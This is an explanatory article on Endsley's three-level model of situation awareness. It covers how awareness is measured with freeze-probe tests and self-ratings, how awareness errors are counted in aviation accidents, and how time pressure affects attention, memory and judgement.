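# Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and how each fails under time pressure

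## What situation awareness is and how people build it

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the current state of the situation they are acting in, what that state means for their goals, and what will probably happen next. An airline pilot with good situation awareness knows how much fuel is left, understands that a headwind has made the plane burn more than planned, and expects to arrive with too little in reserve. The term comes from aviation and is now used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field apply it to air traffic controllers, power plant operators, fire commanders and drivers, who all have to make decisions while the situation keeps changing.

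Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, developed the best-known model of situation awareness, which divides it into three levels. Perception (Level 1) is noticing the status of the elements that matter to the task, such as a fuel reading, and how they change. Comprehension (Level 2) is combining those elements and understanding what they mean for one's goals. Projection (Level 3) is anticipating how the situation will develop in the near future.

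### From fighter pilots to a theory

Pilots were using the idea of situation awareness long before anyone studied it. Endsley, in a conference paper collected in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994), dates it to the military aircrews of the First World War. American fighter crews returning from Korea and Vietnam reportedly used the phrase itself and believed that good situation awareness decided dogfights, because the winning pilot read the opponent's move and anticipated the next one a fraction of a second sooner. By 1983 the phrase had appeared in the engineering literature, in a description of a prototype touch-screen navigation display, and over the following years situation awareness became a goal of aircraft design.

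The phrase became widespread before people agreed on what it meant. Lloyd Hitchcock, a consultant who worked on air traffic control, listed some of the rival definitions in his paper for the same volume. Two researchers had called situation awareness a pilot's "knowledge about his surroundings in light of his mission goals". Others had called it a skill, and one author a "sixth sense". If it is knowledge, a designer can improve it with a better display. If it is a skill, pilots need training, and if it is a sixth sense, recruiters need to select people who have it.

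Endsley treated situation awareness as knowledge and published a definition in 1988. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) then set out the full theory, explaining how attention and working memory limit situation awareness and how mental models and goals help people get round those limits. In *Situation Awareness*, a review of her 1995 work, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2008) fairly credits her with consolidating a decade of existing research. In a 1994 paper, Endsley had called her account a framework model, meaning a description that draws together findings from several fields, and had acknowledged that little research had addressed situation awareness directly. Much of the evidence for the theory therefore comes from general laboratory work on attention and memory and from studies of experts on the job. This evidence supported the separate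 parts of the theory, but the way she combined them was still largely a proposal.

### The 1988 definition

Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three parts. The first is perceiving the "elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", the second is "comprehension of their meaning", and the third is projecting what state they will be in "in the near future". She was still using the same wording in 2000, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society.

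The *elements* are whatever a person needs to know about to do a particular job. For a pilot, the list in Endsley's talk includes obvious elements such as altitude, heading, terrain and other aircraft, but also radio settings, icing and how far the remaining fuel will go. A factory operator needs to know about machines, parts and backlogs. Endsley thought the elements were the one part of situation awareness that nobody could specify for every field at once, so anyone applying the definition first has to work out the elements for their own field.

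The phrase *within a volume of time and space* limits what a person needs to know about, by time as well as distance. Two airliners flying head-on at 900 km/h each close 30 km every minute, so at 60 km apart they are two minutes from meeting. A third airliner, 20 km behind one of them on the same track and at the same speed, may never matter. Ranking the aircraft by distance alone would put them in the wrong order. The volume also changes with the task. Endsley's 1994 paper describes a boundary that grows and shrinks as a person's goals change, with some elements inside it mattering more than others. In a power station, the boundary depends more on function than on distance. After a fault in the cooling circuit, an operator may need to monitor pumps and valves that they could safely ignore an hour earlier.

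*Comprehension of their meaning* covers both how the elements fit together and what they imply for the person's goals. In one of Endsley's examples, a military pilot perceives three enemy aircraft close together in a certain area and comprehends what their spacing and position indicate about their objective. She suggests that a novice may perceive as much as an expert but comprehend much less.

*Projection in the near future* has no fixed time horizon. A driver projects a few seconds ahead, to whether the car in front is about to stop. An air traffic controller projects which runways will be free and which flight paths will conflict. A factory scheduler looks further ahead than either, to the next bottleneck.

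### A worked example

Suppose a 100 m³ tank contains 70 m³ of liquid. Liquid flows in at 5 m³ a minute and out at 3 m³ a minute, and the operator wants to keep the level constant.

- **Level 1:** the operator reads the instruments: 70 m³ in the tank, 5 m³ a minute in, 3 m³ a minute out.
- **Level 2:** the operator combines the two flows, 5 − 3 = 2, and understands that the contents are rising by 2 m³ a minute when they ought to be steady.
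- **Level 3:** the operator projects that the remaining space will fill in (100 − 70) ÷ 2 = 15 minutes, after which the tank will overflow.

Comprehension here consists of doing the subtraction and judging that the result is a problem. That judgement depends on the operator's goal. If the operator were filling the tank for a delivery, the same rise of 2 m³ a minute would be what they wanted.

The line between the levels also depends on the equipment. A better display could do the subtraction and show a rise of 2 m³ a minute as a single figure. Endsley counts the dynamics of an element as part of Level 1, so the operator would then perceive the rise directly, and only the judgement would remain for Level 2. (Researchers dispute whether the levels are stages that people pass through in order; the example needs only that they are different things to know.)

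The projection depends on knowledge that none of the three instruments shows. The operator has to know the tank's capacity and assume that both flows will hold steady and nothing will intervene. If a float switch stops the inflow at 95 m³, an operator who knows about it will project that the inflow stops in 12.5 minutes and nothing spills. An operator who doesn't know about the switch will wrongly predict a spill, even with correct arithmetic.

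### Awareness, assessment, decision and performance

In another of the 1994 papers, the psychologist Richard Pew used "situation assessment" for the work of finding out what is going on, such as the state of the tank, and "situation awareness" for the resulting knowledge. Assessment takes effort that the person's other tasks also need, so a busy operator with excellent instruments can still know very little. Awareness also affects assessment, because what a person already believes about the situation steers where they look next.

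Pew distinguished between ideal, achievable and actual awareness. The ideal is everything that experts, studying a situation at leisure, conclude a crew ought to know. The achievable is the smaller part that a crew could know, given well-designed sources of information and the ordinary limits of human thought. A crew's actual awareness is usually smaller again. It seems unfair, as Pew says, to judge a crew against the ideal when it could only have reached the achievable.

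Awareness is also separate from the decision that follows it. Suppose the tank operator correctly works out that the tank will overflow in 15 minutes. The next shift is due in 10, so the operator decides to leave the problem to a colleague. The colleague arrives late and the tank overflows. The operator perceived, comprehended and projected correctly, but made a bad decision.

A second operator might misread the inflow as 3 m³ a minute, conclude that the level is steady and do nothing. If the feed pump then breaks down five minutes later for an unrelated reason, the tank will not overflow, even though the operator's awareness was poor. A supervisor who looked only at results would praise the second operator and discipline the first, without learning what either of them knew. Performance can also be poor when the decision was good. A third operator might understand everything, choose to close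 the inlet valve, and find that it has jammed.

Endsley's example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone on board. Drawing on an account by the psychologist Gary Klein, she argues that the crew mistook the airliner for a hostile aircraft because its identification signals were confusing and they had no direct information about changes in its altitude. She places the error in that belief rather than in the policy of warning the aircraft and firing if it ignored the warning. If she is right, a display showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped a great deal, while training the crew in decision-making would have helped little.

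Endsley goes further and says that even the best-trained people will decide wrongly if their awareness is inaccurate or incomplete. The second tank operator is a counterexample, since doing nothing turned out to be harmless. It is safer to say that good awareness improves the odds of a good decision. Her case for putting awareness at the centre of decision-making rests on studies of experts. Klein found that fire commanders rarely compared options. They usually worked out what kind of fire they faced, and the right action came to mind with the answer. Earlier research on chess players had suggested the same. In such cases comprehension and decision are hard to separate, though a commander can still recognise a fire correctly and respond badly.

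### Attention, memory and stored patterns

People build all three levels with limited mental capacity. The senses first register a scene in parallel, picking up colour, movement, simple shapes and how close things are to one another. Whatever stands out is then likely to receive focused attention. Endsley's 1994 paper cites a study by Martin Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, who found that pilots divided their limited attention among elements according to how much each could contribute to the task. Once attention is fully used, people can learn more about one element only by learning less about another.

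What a person attends to passes into working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information while they use it. The tank operator has to keep the volume, the capacity and two flow rates there, and do a subtraction and a division with them. Projection is especially demanding because the person must keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the future state. This is easy with one tank but soon becomes impossible with six tanks that feed one another. Fracker suspected that working memory was the main bottleneck in situation awareness.

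Experienced people get round the bottleneck by drawing on long-term memory. Endsley's account relies on two kinds of stored knowledge, mental models and schemas. A mental model is lasting knowledge of what a kind of system is for, how its parts affect one another, and how it is likely to behave. A schema is a stored pattern of a typical situation, with gaps that the person fills in from the case at hand. An operator with years on the same plant may see the level rising while the outflow falls and immediately recognise both a blocked outlet filter and what is likely to happen next, with hardly any arithmetic. The operator may also recall a script, a stored sequence of actions for that kind of situation.

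A person's situation model, unlike their mental model, is the state they believe the system is in now. An operator's mental model of tanks includes the rule that the level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, while the situation model includes the belief that this tank is at 70 m³ and rising. Either model can be wrong. Hitchcock argued from his experience with air traffic control that people almost never have no picture of the situation at all, even when colleagues say a controller has lost it, and that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones. He gave no count to support this, but it fits the second tank operator, who had a clear and confident picture of a steady tank.

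In the 1995 theory, the benefit of stored patterns is a hypothesis, and studies of fire commanders and chess players make it plausible. Practised people do much of their work automatically, with little demand on attention, but Endsley's talk lists limited awareness of novel cues as a drawback. For example, an operator who recognises a blocked filter at a glance may be slow to notice that this time the outlet pipe has cracked.

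Pew divided memory more finely, borrowing from a theory of how people understand written text. At any moment, a person is actively thinking about a few items. They can recall the rest of the current situation fairly quickly, but retrieving anything else they know takes effort or a strong cue. A pilot following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the path down to the runway, will notice a change in its indicator immediately and an odd engine noise almost as soon. The pilot may barely register a radio message about something unrelated seconds before touchdown.

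### Goals, expectations and surprises

What a person is trying to do largely determines which of the many available elements they notice. Endsley's talk presents this as a loop. The person's current goal determines which mental model they use, and the goal and model together direct their attention to certain elements. The model then helps them understand what they perceive and project what comes next. Based on the resulting awareness, they may keep the goal or choose a different one, and the loop begins again.

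Expectations, like goals, affect what people perceive. Laboratory studies cited in Endsley's 1994 paper found that people perceive something more readily when they know in advance where it will appear, or what form or colour it will have. Expectations also affect how people interpret what they perceive. Pew's example is the Northwest Airlines aircraft that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987 because its flaps were not set. Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Windshear and unset flaps feel similar from the cockpit, and the crew had only windshear in mind. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, Pew wrote, they interpreted the symptoms as windshear and responded to that.

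A person guided only by goals would never notice anything they were not looking for. Endsley therefore pairs goal-driven processing with data-driven processing, in which a striking cue captures attention whatever the person is doing. For example, a pilot who is descending towards her destination and wants to land on time watches her speed, her height and the aircraft ahead. Then she smells smoke. She was not checking for it, but now her goal is to reach the nearest usable runway. The distance to a small airfield that she had no reason to think about a minute ago becomes the most important element, and her arrival time no longer matters. Her attention follows the new goal until something else interrupts it.

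People constantly alternate between the two modes, and too much of either does harm. Someone who responds to every cue will finish nothing, and someone who follows a single goal may miss signs that the goal no longer makes sense. Endsley calls knowledge that serves one goal local situation awareness. Global situation awareness is an understanding across goals, which a person needs to tell which goal should be active. The pilot above could have had excellent local awareness of her approach without knowing where the nearest other runway was.

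### Time in the model

An operator who reads a tank's volume as 70 m³ and, a minute later, as 72 m³ can tell that it is rising. One reading alone wouldn't show this unless the operator also read the flow meters. For this reason, Endsley insists that people build up situation awareness over time, even though it is knowledge held at one moment. That knowledge includes something about the recent past and the near future.

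That knowledge includes how long remains before the overflow and how soon each element will matter. A tanker lorry due in 40 minutes can wait, but the overflow drain, which the liquid will reach in 15, needs checking now. The operator also has to know the speed of change, which determines how quickly a reading goes out of date. If the operator turns away for five minutes and still assumes 70 m³, the true figure is 80 m³ and a third of the spare time has gone.

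The operator also needs time to respond. Suppose walking to the inlet valve and closing it takes nine minutes, and liquid flows in at the full rate until the valve shuts. The operator then has six minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. If they start for the valve any later, the tank will overflow however well they understand the problem. If the inflow were 8 m³ a minute instead of 5, the contents would rise by 5 m³ a minute and the tank would fill in six minutes. That is less than the nine minutes needed to close the valve, so the operator would be too late from the first reading.

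## How situation awareness is measured and its failures counted

Results are a poor guide to awareness, as the tank operators showed, so researchers need another way to find out what a person knew. In a simulator, they can pause the simulation and ask. After a real accident, they must infer it from records and testimony, then sort the failures they find by level.

### A freeze-probe test, step by step

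The most studied test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter halts a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator about the situation.

Preparation starts with a goal-directed task analysis, which establishes what the operator needs to know. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe how analysts interview experts and build a hierarchy of goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. For example, one goal of an air traffic controller is to prevent collisions, which involves deciding whether two aircraft on converging paths need new instructions. To decide, the controller needs to know each aircraft's position and altitude (Level 1), whether each is following its assigned route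 and altitude (Level 2), and whether their paths will conflict (Level 3).

The analysts then turn these requirements into questions, such as:

- **Level 1:** What is the altitude of the aircraft marked on this map?
- **Level 2:** Which aircraft are not following their assigned route or altitude?
- **Level 3:** Which pairs of aircraft will come too close within two minutes if they stay on their present courses?

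*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, gathers the recommended settings for tests that freeze a simulation to question participants. Participants first practise in three to five trials. In the real trials, the first freeze comes at least three minutes into the scenario, when people have had time to build a picture of the situation. Each scenario has at least two or three freezes, at random moments three to six minutes apart, so that nobody can prepare for them. At each freeze, the displays go blank and the participant answers 10 to 15 questions. The simulation resumes within two minutes.

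To score the test, the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record of the true situation or, for questions that call for judgement, with the answers of experts who had all the facts. The experimenter then reports the percentage of correct answers separately for each question or level. Suppose a new display raises the score at Level 2 from 60% to 80% but lowers it at Level 1 from 80% to 60%. The average is 70% with either display, so a combined score would hide both effects.

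### Live questions and self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues while the operator answers questions. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready, with the displays still in view. The experimenter records how long each correct answer takes. A controller who already knows an aircraft's altitude answers immediately. One who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track of the aircraft has to search. SPAM therefore gives some credit for knowing where to find information, while SAGAT gives none.

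SPAM and SAGAT each have a drawback for research on time pressure. Endsley argues that SPAM samples operators' awareness at the wrong moments, because they can put off a question until they are less busy. SAGAT tests people at busy moments but freezes the simulation while they answer. Its score can show what someone had taken in under time pressure, but a controller who works out a conflict during the freeze might not have done so while the traffic was moving.

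Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators usually rate themselves after the task on three things: their understanding of the situation (U), the demand it made on their attention (D), and the supply of attention they had available (S). The formula is

SART score = U − (D − S).

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 15, demand at 9 and supply at 12, which gives a SART score of 15 − (9 − 12) = 18. In a busier session, the operator rates demand at 15 but gives understanding and supply the same ratings as before, so the score falls to 15 − (15 − 12) = 12. This is why critics say SART largely measures workload. A study of time pressure that relied on SART could report a loss of awareness when the only change was that people felt busier.

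SART scores also mostly fail to match the results of objective tests. Endsley concluded from a 2020 review that self-ratings show how confident people are in their awareness. That confidence is still worth measuring, because someone who is confident and wrong has little reason to check. Self-ratings also depend on how the task turned out, because people who succeed tend to think they understood the situation.

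Pausing the task and questioning the pilot are both unsuitable during a real flight, so researchers have looked for physical signs of awareness. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 29 participants, and used light to track blood oxygen in the brains of 24, as they worked on a complex task. Eye tracking is more common, but it shows only where people look, which mainly concerns Level 1. Most of these signals also change with workload and stress, so a researcher studying time pressure would struggle to tell whether a change meant that someone knew less or was trying harder.

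### Does a freeze test memory, and do live questions add work?

Participants in a SAGAT test answer with the displays blank, so they can report only what they remember. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that halting the simulation might disturb the awareness the test is meant to measure, and that the questions could prompt people to recall things they would not otherwise have had in mind.

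*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) reports a study in which experienced drivers answered more questions correctly than novices when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed visible. The blank screen arguably captured the part of the experienced drivers' skill that matters in traffic, though a critic could conclude that SAGAT had tested their memory. They had taken in and kept more of the scene while it was moving, as drivers must on a real road.

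Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. If SAGAT were simply a memory test, people with better working memory should have scored higher. SAGAT may still miss knowledge that people can't report. For example, an expert may respond correctly to a cue without being able to name it afterwards.

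Endsley also compared how much the two methods interfere with the task. Of 15 studies that tested SPAM for interference, six (40%) found that it harmed performance or increased workload. None of 11 studies found either effect for SAGAT. Both sets of studies are small, and one study in construction found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. A SAGAT freeze might also change what people know without making them perform worse. For example, a controller who has just answered a question about altitudes may watch altitudes more closely for the rest of the session.

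### How well the scores detect differences and predict performance

In her meta-analysis, Endsley also calculated how often each test detected a difference in awareness where theory predicted one, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies and SPAM in 64% of those that used it. Many researchers had departed from the SAGAT procedure by asking questions only at the end of a trial or by combining all the answers into one score. SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure and had enough participants and, by subtraction, in about 80% of the other 88.

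A high detection rate is encouraging, but it does not measure the size of the differences. The method also depends on the assumption that the differences were real. If a new display did not change awareness, a test that found no difference was right, but this method counts it as a miss, which lowers the rate. Selective publication could raise the rate, because researchers may be less inclined to publish a test that found no difference.

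Endsley also concluded that SAGAT scores predict performance well. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to her statistics in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, a response to the version of her paper that appeared online in 2019. They argued that selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates effects. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.3, only about a quarter of such studies would reach 0.44 by luck. A reviewer who averaged only those studies would report a correlation of at least 0.44, much stronger than the real one.

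Bakdash and colleagues published their own meta-analysis in 2022. According to Green and colleagues, it found that SART predicted performance only weakly, and that SAGAT and SPAM predicted it about equally well. *Measuring Situation Awareness* instead ranks SAGAT above SPAM, but notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which eases the worry that she was judging her own test but doesn't address the complaint about how she combined the results.

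A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. By convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would account for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3² = 0.09). A modest link makes sense if awareness improves the odds of a good result without guaranteeing it. In sport, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because a player who reads the game well still has to be fast enough to reach the ball.

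### A taxonomy of errors

Simulator tests measure what people know under conditions an experimenter chose. To learn how awareness fails in real work, Endsley sorted errors by the level at which they occur. The examples here use the tank from the previous section.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information not available | The outflow meter is broken |
| 1 | Information hard to detect | Glare hides the reading |
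| 1 | Failure to monitor | The reading is in plain view, but the operator doesn't look |
| 1 | Misperception | The operator reads an inflow of 5 as 3 |
| 1 | Memory loss | The operator reads the meter, takes a phone call and forgets the figure |
| 2 | Missing or poor mental model | A trainee reads both flows but doesn't know what the difference means |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | The operator interprets the readings as if the tank were of another type |
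| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | The operator assumes a valve is open because it usually is |
| 3 | Missing or poor mental model | The operator knows the level is rising but can't tell when the tank will fill |
| 3 | Over-projection of a trend | The operator expects the rise to continue, although a float switch will stop it |

Levels 2 and 3 also have a category for errors that fit nowhere else.

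The Level 1 category includes both equipment failures and failures of attention. An operator with a broken meter could not have known the outflow, however carefully they looked. In a commentary for *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (edited by Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings concluded that the designer has to fix the system if the information never reaches operators in a usable form. He added that if experts consistently know less than the available information would allow, the cause may be poor presentation or poor training.

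Memory loss fits oddly in Level 1, because the person perceived the information before forgetting it. Endsley's choice to put it there makes sense if Level 1 means having the basic facts when they matter, but it increases the share of errors counted as failures of perception.

### Counting errors in accidents and incidents

In *A Taxonomy of Situation Awareness Errors* (1995), Endsley applied the taxonomy to official reports on airline accidents and identified 32 errors of awareness. Twenty-three (72%) were at Level 1, seven (22%) at Level 2 and two (6%) at Level 3. These are percentages of errors rather than accidents, and one accident can involve several errors.

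In 26.6% of the accidents, the crew made a poor decision even though they appeared to have adequate awareness, according to a later article by Endsley quoted in the blog post *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley’s Article* (2019). These crews resemble the tank operator who foresaw the overflow and left it to the next shift. Investigators can rarely confirm what a crew understood, so some of these crews may have been less aware than they appeared.

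Debra Jones and Endsley then studied a larger set of less serious events from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), an American programme in which pilots and others voluntarily report incidents. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021), a paper on complacency about automation, reproduces some of their results, which cover 143 incidents from January 1986 to May 1992.

Jones and Endsley published two versions of the study, in 1995 and 1996, with different percentages. Failure to monitor accounts for 37.2% of all awareness errors in the 1995 version and 35% in the 1996 version. The 1996 version places 76% of errors at Level 1, so failure to monitor makes up almost half of the errors at that level. Memory loss, often after a distraction or interruption, accounts for 8.4% of all errors and is counted in Level 1. Classifying it elsewhere would still leave about 68% of errors at Level 1.

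The two studies found similar shares of errors at Level 1, 72% in the accidents and 76% in the 1996 version of the incident study. Since Endsley worked on both and used the same categories, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. A separate NASA project had broadly similar results. In 107 ASRS reports of crews neglecting one task while attending to another, 69% of the neglected tasks involved a failure to monitor, such as not checking the aircraft's status or position.

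### What the counts cannot show

All of these studies work backwards from a bad outcome. Accident investigators infer what a crew knew from recordings, instruments and any survivors' accounts, and they already know which reading turned out to be crucial. Pilots who file a report also know how the event ended. A missed altitude leaves a clear trace because the aircraft flew through it, but a failure to think ahead may leave none, and the pilot may not recognise it as an error. Level 3 failures could therefore be more common than the two counted in Endsley's accident study suggest.

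The reports are selective as well. Pilots can report only what they noticed, and many won't bother to report a mistake they caught in a few seconds. The NASA researchers chose incidents with competing tasks, so their 69% figure covers what crews neglect when tasks compete and can't be used to estimate how often competing tasks cause trouble. Billings raised a more basic objection, that it is circular to explain an error by a loss of awareness.

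An early error can also hide later ones. A crew that never sees the fuel reading cannot misunderstand it, so an analyst will record only a failure of perception. Suppose that in 100 accidents, each level fails 70% of the time once the crew reaches it. Perception fails in 70 cases, comprehension in 21 of the remaining 30, and projection in about six of the remaining nine. Those 97 errors divide into 72%, 22% and 6%, the same shares that Endsley found, even though perception in this example is no more likely to fail than the other two levels are once reached.

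The 70% figure is invented to fit the pattern, and real cases can contain more than one error. With a failure rate of 10% at each level, the shares would be much more even, about 37%, 33% and 30%. So hidden errors could explain the whole pattern only if failures were very common in the cases studied. That is possible in a collection made up entirely of accidents, but nobody has measured it. The counts show the level where analysts most often found an error, which may not be where people are most likely to fail.

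The biggest gap in the evidence on time pressure is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose 60% of reports of awareness errors mentioned that the crew was short of time. If crews were short of time on 60% of all flights, time pressure would make no difference to the risk. If they were short of time on only 20% of flights, a hurried flight would be six times as likely as an unhurried one to produce such a report (60 ÷ 20 = 3, against 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5). Neither of Endsley's studies reports how many hurried flights went well, so neither can show how much time pressure increases the risk of an error at any level.

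Experiments can fill part of the gap by questioning people during a known sequence of events. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, re-created real air traffic control errors and questioned 20 controllers at two points about their awareness and workload. The researchers knew where every aircraft had been, so they didn't have to infer from the outcome what the controllers had missed. But these controllers watched the traffic without directing it, and may not have felt the time pressure the original controllers were under.

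## What time pressure does to attention, memory and judgement

A person is under time pressure when a task needs nearly as much time as they have, or more. The simplest measure is a ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

*Combining time and intensity effects* describes a model of mental load based on the ratio of time required to time available, tested in a simulation of air traffic control. The time required is how long a controller needs to process the information, and the time available is how long the decision allows. At a ratio of 0.5, a person could do the task twice before the deadline. At 1 there is no slack, and above 1 they can't finish without changing how they work. In the model, the ratio determines both how loaded controllers feel and how well they perform.

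### Workload, stress, fatigue and pace

If that model is right, time pressure and workload tend to rise together, but workload can be high when time pressure is low. Someone with an hour to do ten minutes of hard mental arithmetic has a demanding task and plenty of time. In the flight simulator study *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots rated their own awareness lower when they had a second task besides flying. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0, mostly because they felt more demand on their attention. Their ratings of how well they understood the situation did not change significantly. This finding is about workload, so it isn't evidence that hurried pilots understand less.

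Fatigue can create time pressure even when the deadline stays the same. If a job takes a rested operator 90 seconds and a tired one 150, a 120-second limit gives ratios of time needed to time available of 0.75 and 1.25. A fast-changing environment usually shortens the time available, but a slow one can create just as much pressure. Two ships on a collision course may take 20 minutes to meet, but the crew may need 30 to work out what to do. Szalma and Teo (2012) tested a theory of stress that also separates how fast information arrives from how it is structured. For example, a single dial that changes every second makes a different demand from twenty scattered dials that change once an hour.

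Stress is a broader term than time pressure. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) lists time pressure as a psychological stressor, along with fear, uncertainty and worry about one's career, and lists noise, heat and vibration as physical stressors. A finding about stress may therefore come from an experiment without time pressure.

### What the operator believes about the time left

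People respond to their own estimate of the ratio, which is a projection and so can be wrong. An operator who needs 180 seconds and has 120 faces a ratio of 1.5. If they believe they have 240 seconds, the ratio seems to be 0.75, so they work at their usual pace and run out of time without feeling hurried. If they believe they have only 60, the ratio seems to be 3, and they cut far more of the task than they need to.

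Estimating the time available also takes effort. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew (1990) pointed out that much of the information reaching a pilot can wait, but the pilot also has to work out how long. Keeping track of time may itself use up mental capacity, according to research reviewed in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016). People also misjudge how much time has passed. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) studied the ratio of perceived time to clock time in *Perceived Time as a Measure of Mental Workload*. If 100 seconds have passed and an operator thinks it was 80, the ratio is 0.8 and the operator overestimates the time left by 20 seconds.

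People can feel pressed for reasons other than a lack of time. In the route-planning experiment *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, participants rated their stress higher when messages emphasized urgency, but reducing the total time had no significant effect on their ratings. Researchers therefore can't assume that a shorter deadline makes participants feel more stressed, and a supervisor who shouts "hurry" may add stress even when there is enough time.

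### A task that is 60 seconds too long

The tank operator from the earlier examples now runs several connected tanks and has 120 seconds to decide which valve to close. Reading the six instruments takes 40 seconds, interpreting them takes 60, and projecting what each tank will do takes 80. The total is 180 seconds, so the ratio of time required to time available is 1.5, and the operator has to cut 60 seconds from these steps.

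| What the operator does | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the usual pace | 180 s | 60 s too long |
| Uses four of the six instruments | 120 s | Fits, if all the work shrinks in proportion, but a fault that shows only on the other two goes unnoticed |
| Interprets in 20 s instead of 60 | 140 s | Still 20 s too long, with more risk of a wrong diagnosis |
| Skips projection | 100 s | Fits, but the operator doesn't know which tank will overflow first, or when |
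| Does everything 1.5 times as fast | 120 s | Fits, with more risk of error at every level |

An operator who reads fewer instruments saves only about 13 seconds on the reading itself. Most of the time is saved later, because the operator doesn't have to interpret the skipped readings or project from them, but also can't tell whether they mattered.

Faster interpretation isn't enough by itself, because reading and projection already fill the 120 seconds. Skipping projection saves more than enough time, and the operator is tempted to skip it because it comes last and leaving it out causes no immediate difficulty. The operator has a correct diagnosis and may feel that the job is done. They could use the spare 20 seconds to project what will happen to only the tank that looks worst, which is probably the best compromise here.

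With these figures, projection is the easiest level to drop, but that depends on the times chosen and on the operator working through the levels in order. A person might instead look at one tank, guess what it will do, and go back to the instruments to check the guess.

### How people save time

Laboratory studies have found people using several of these shortcuts. Maule and Summers describe two common ones, acceleration (processing information faster) and filtering (keeping the important information and ignoring the rest). In earlier work by Maule and others, people who did more of one tended to do less of the other. Acceleration would put every level at some risk for the tank operator, while filtering would leave gaps in Level 1.

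What people filter out depends on the task. In a 1974 experiment by Peter Wright, people choosing under time pressure gave more weight to negative information and neglected the positive. Later researchers found the opposite in some cases. Maule and Summers reconcile the results by arguing that people keep whichever kind matters more to the choice. If they are right, filtering is sensible when the person already knows what matters, but an operator dealing with an unfamiliar fault may not know.

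Time pressure also changes how people choose between options. People with plenty of time may compare every option on every point, but when time is short they often switch to a simpler rule, such as taking the option that does best on the most important point. The simpler rule can give better results under a deadline, because someone who studies each option thoroughly may run out of time before reaching the best one. Other people fall back on habit, and a few ignore the deadline. In one experiment, the same few participants gave all the late responses.

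Maule and Summers asked 220 professionals to describe a recent decision made under time pressure, to find out whether experienced managers behave in the same way. They reported six ways of adapting, and some saw the pressure as a challenge that improved the decision. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of what managers think they do than of whether it worked. But laboratory studies have found some benefits too. A deadline can make people less swayed by the wording of a problem, and can push them to act when they would otherwise put off a decision.

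### Narrowed attention and early decisions

When people filter information, they keep what they consider important. Under stress, they may also lose track of things simply because those things lie outside the main task. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed experiments on animals and people and concluded that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues they use. At first this can improve performance, because irrelevant cues drop out before relevant ones. With further arousal, relevant cues drop out too. A complicated task should suffer sooner than a simple one, because it depends on more cues.

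In a well-known 1971 study of attentional narrowing, Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were undergoing a simulated dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never rose. The volunteers did a visual task in the centre of their view while responding to lights at the edge. Compared with people outside the chamber, they were more anxious and missed more of the lights, but did about as well on the central task. Endsley and Jones consider such narrowing a serious problem for situation awareness, because the fatal factor in an emergency is often outside what the crew takes to be its main task. Attentional tunnelling in a cockpit may be an example of this narrowing.

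In a 1987 experiment on stress, Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer that recorded which alternatives they looked at. Students who expected electric shocks were more likely than the others to answer before they had seen all the alternatives, and they looked through them less systematically. Endsley and Jones call this early answering premature closure. An operator who does the same might diagnose a blocked filter before reading the instrument that points to a cracked pipe.

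Both experiments used threat to create stress, and Keinan's students had no time limit, so strictly speaking neither shows what time pressure does. Time pressure may well have similar effects when it frightens people, but an operator can also be short of time and fairly calm. The distinction is easy to miss because Endsley and Jones cite Wright's time-pressure experiment alongside research on threat, as evidence about stress in general.

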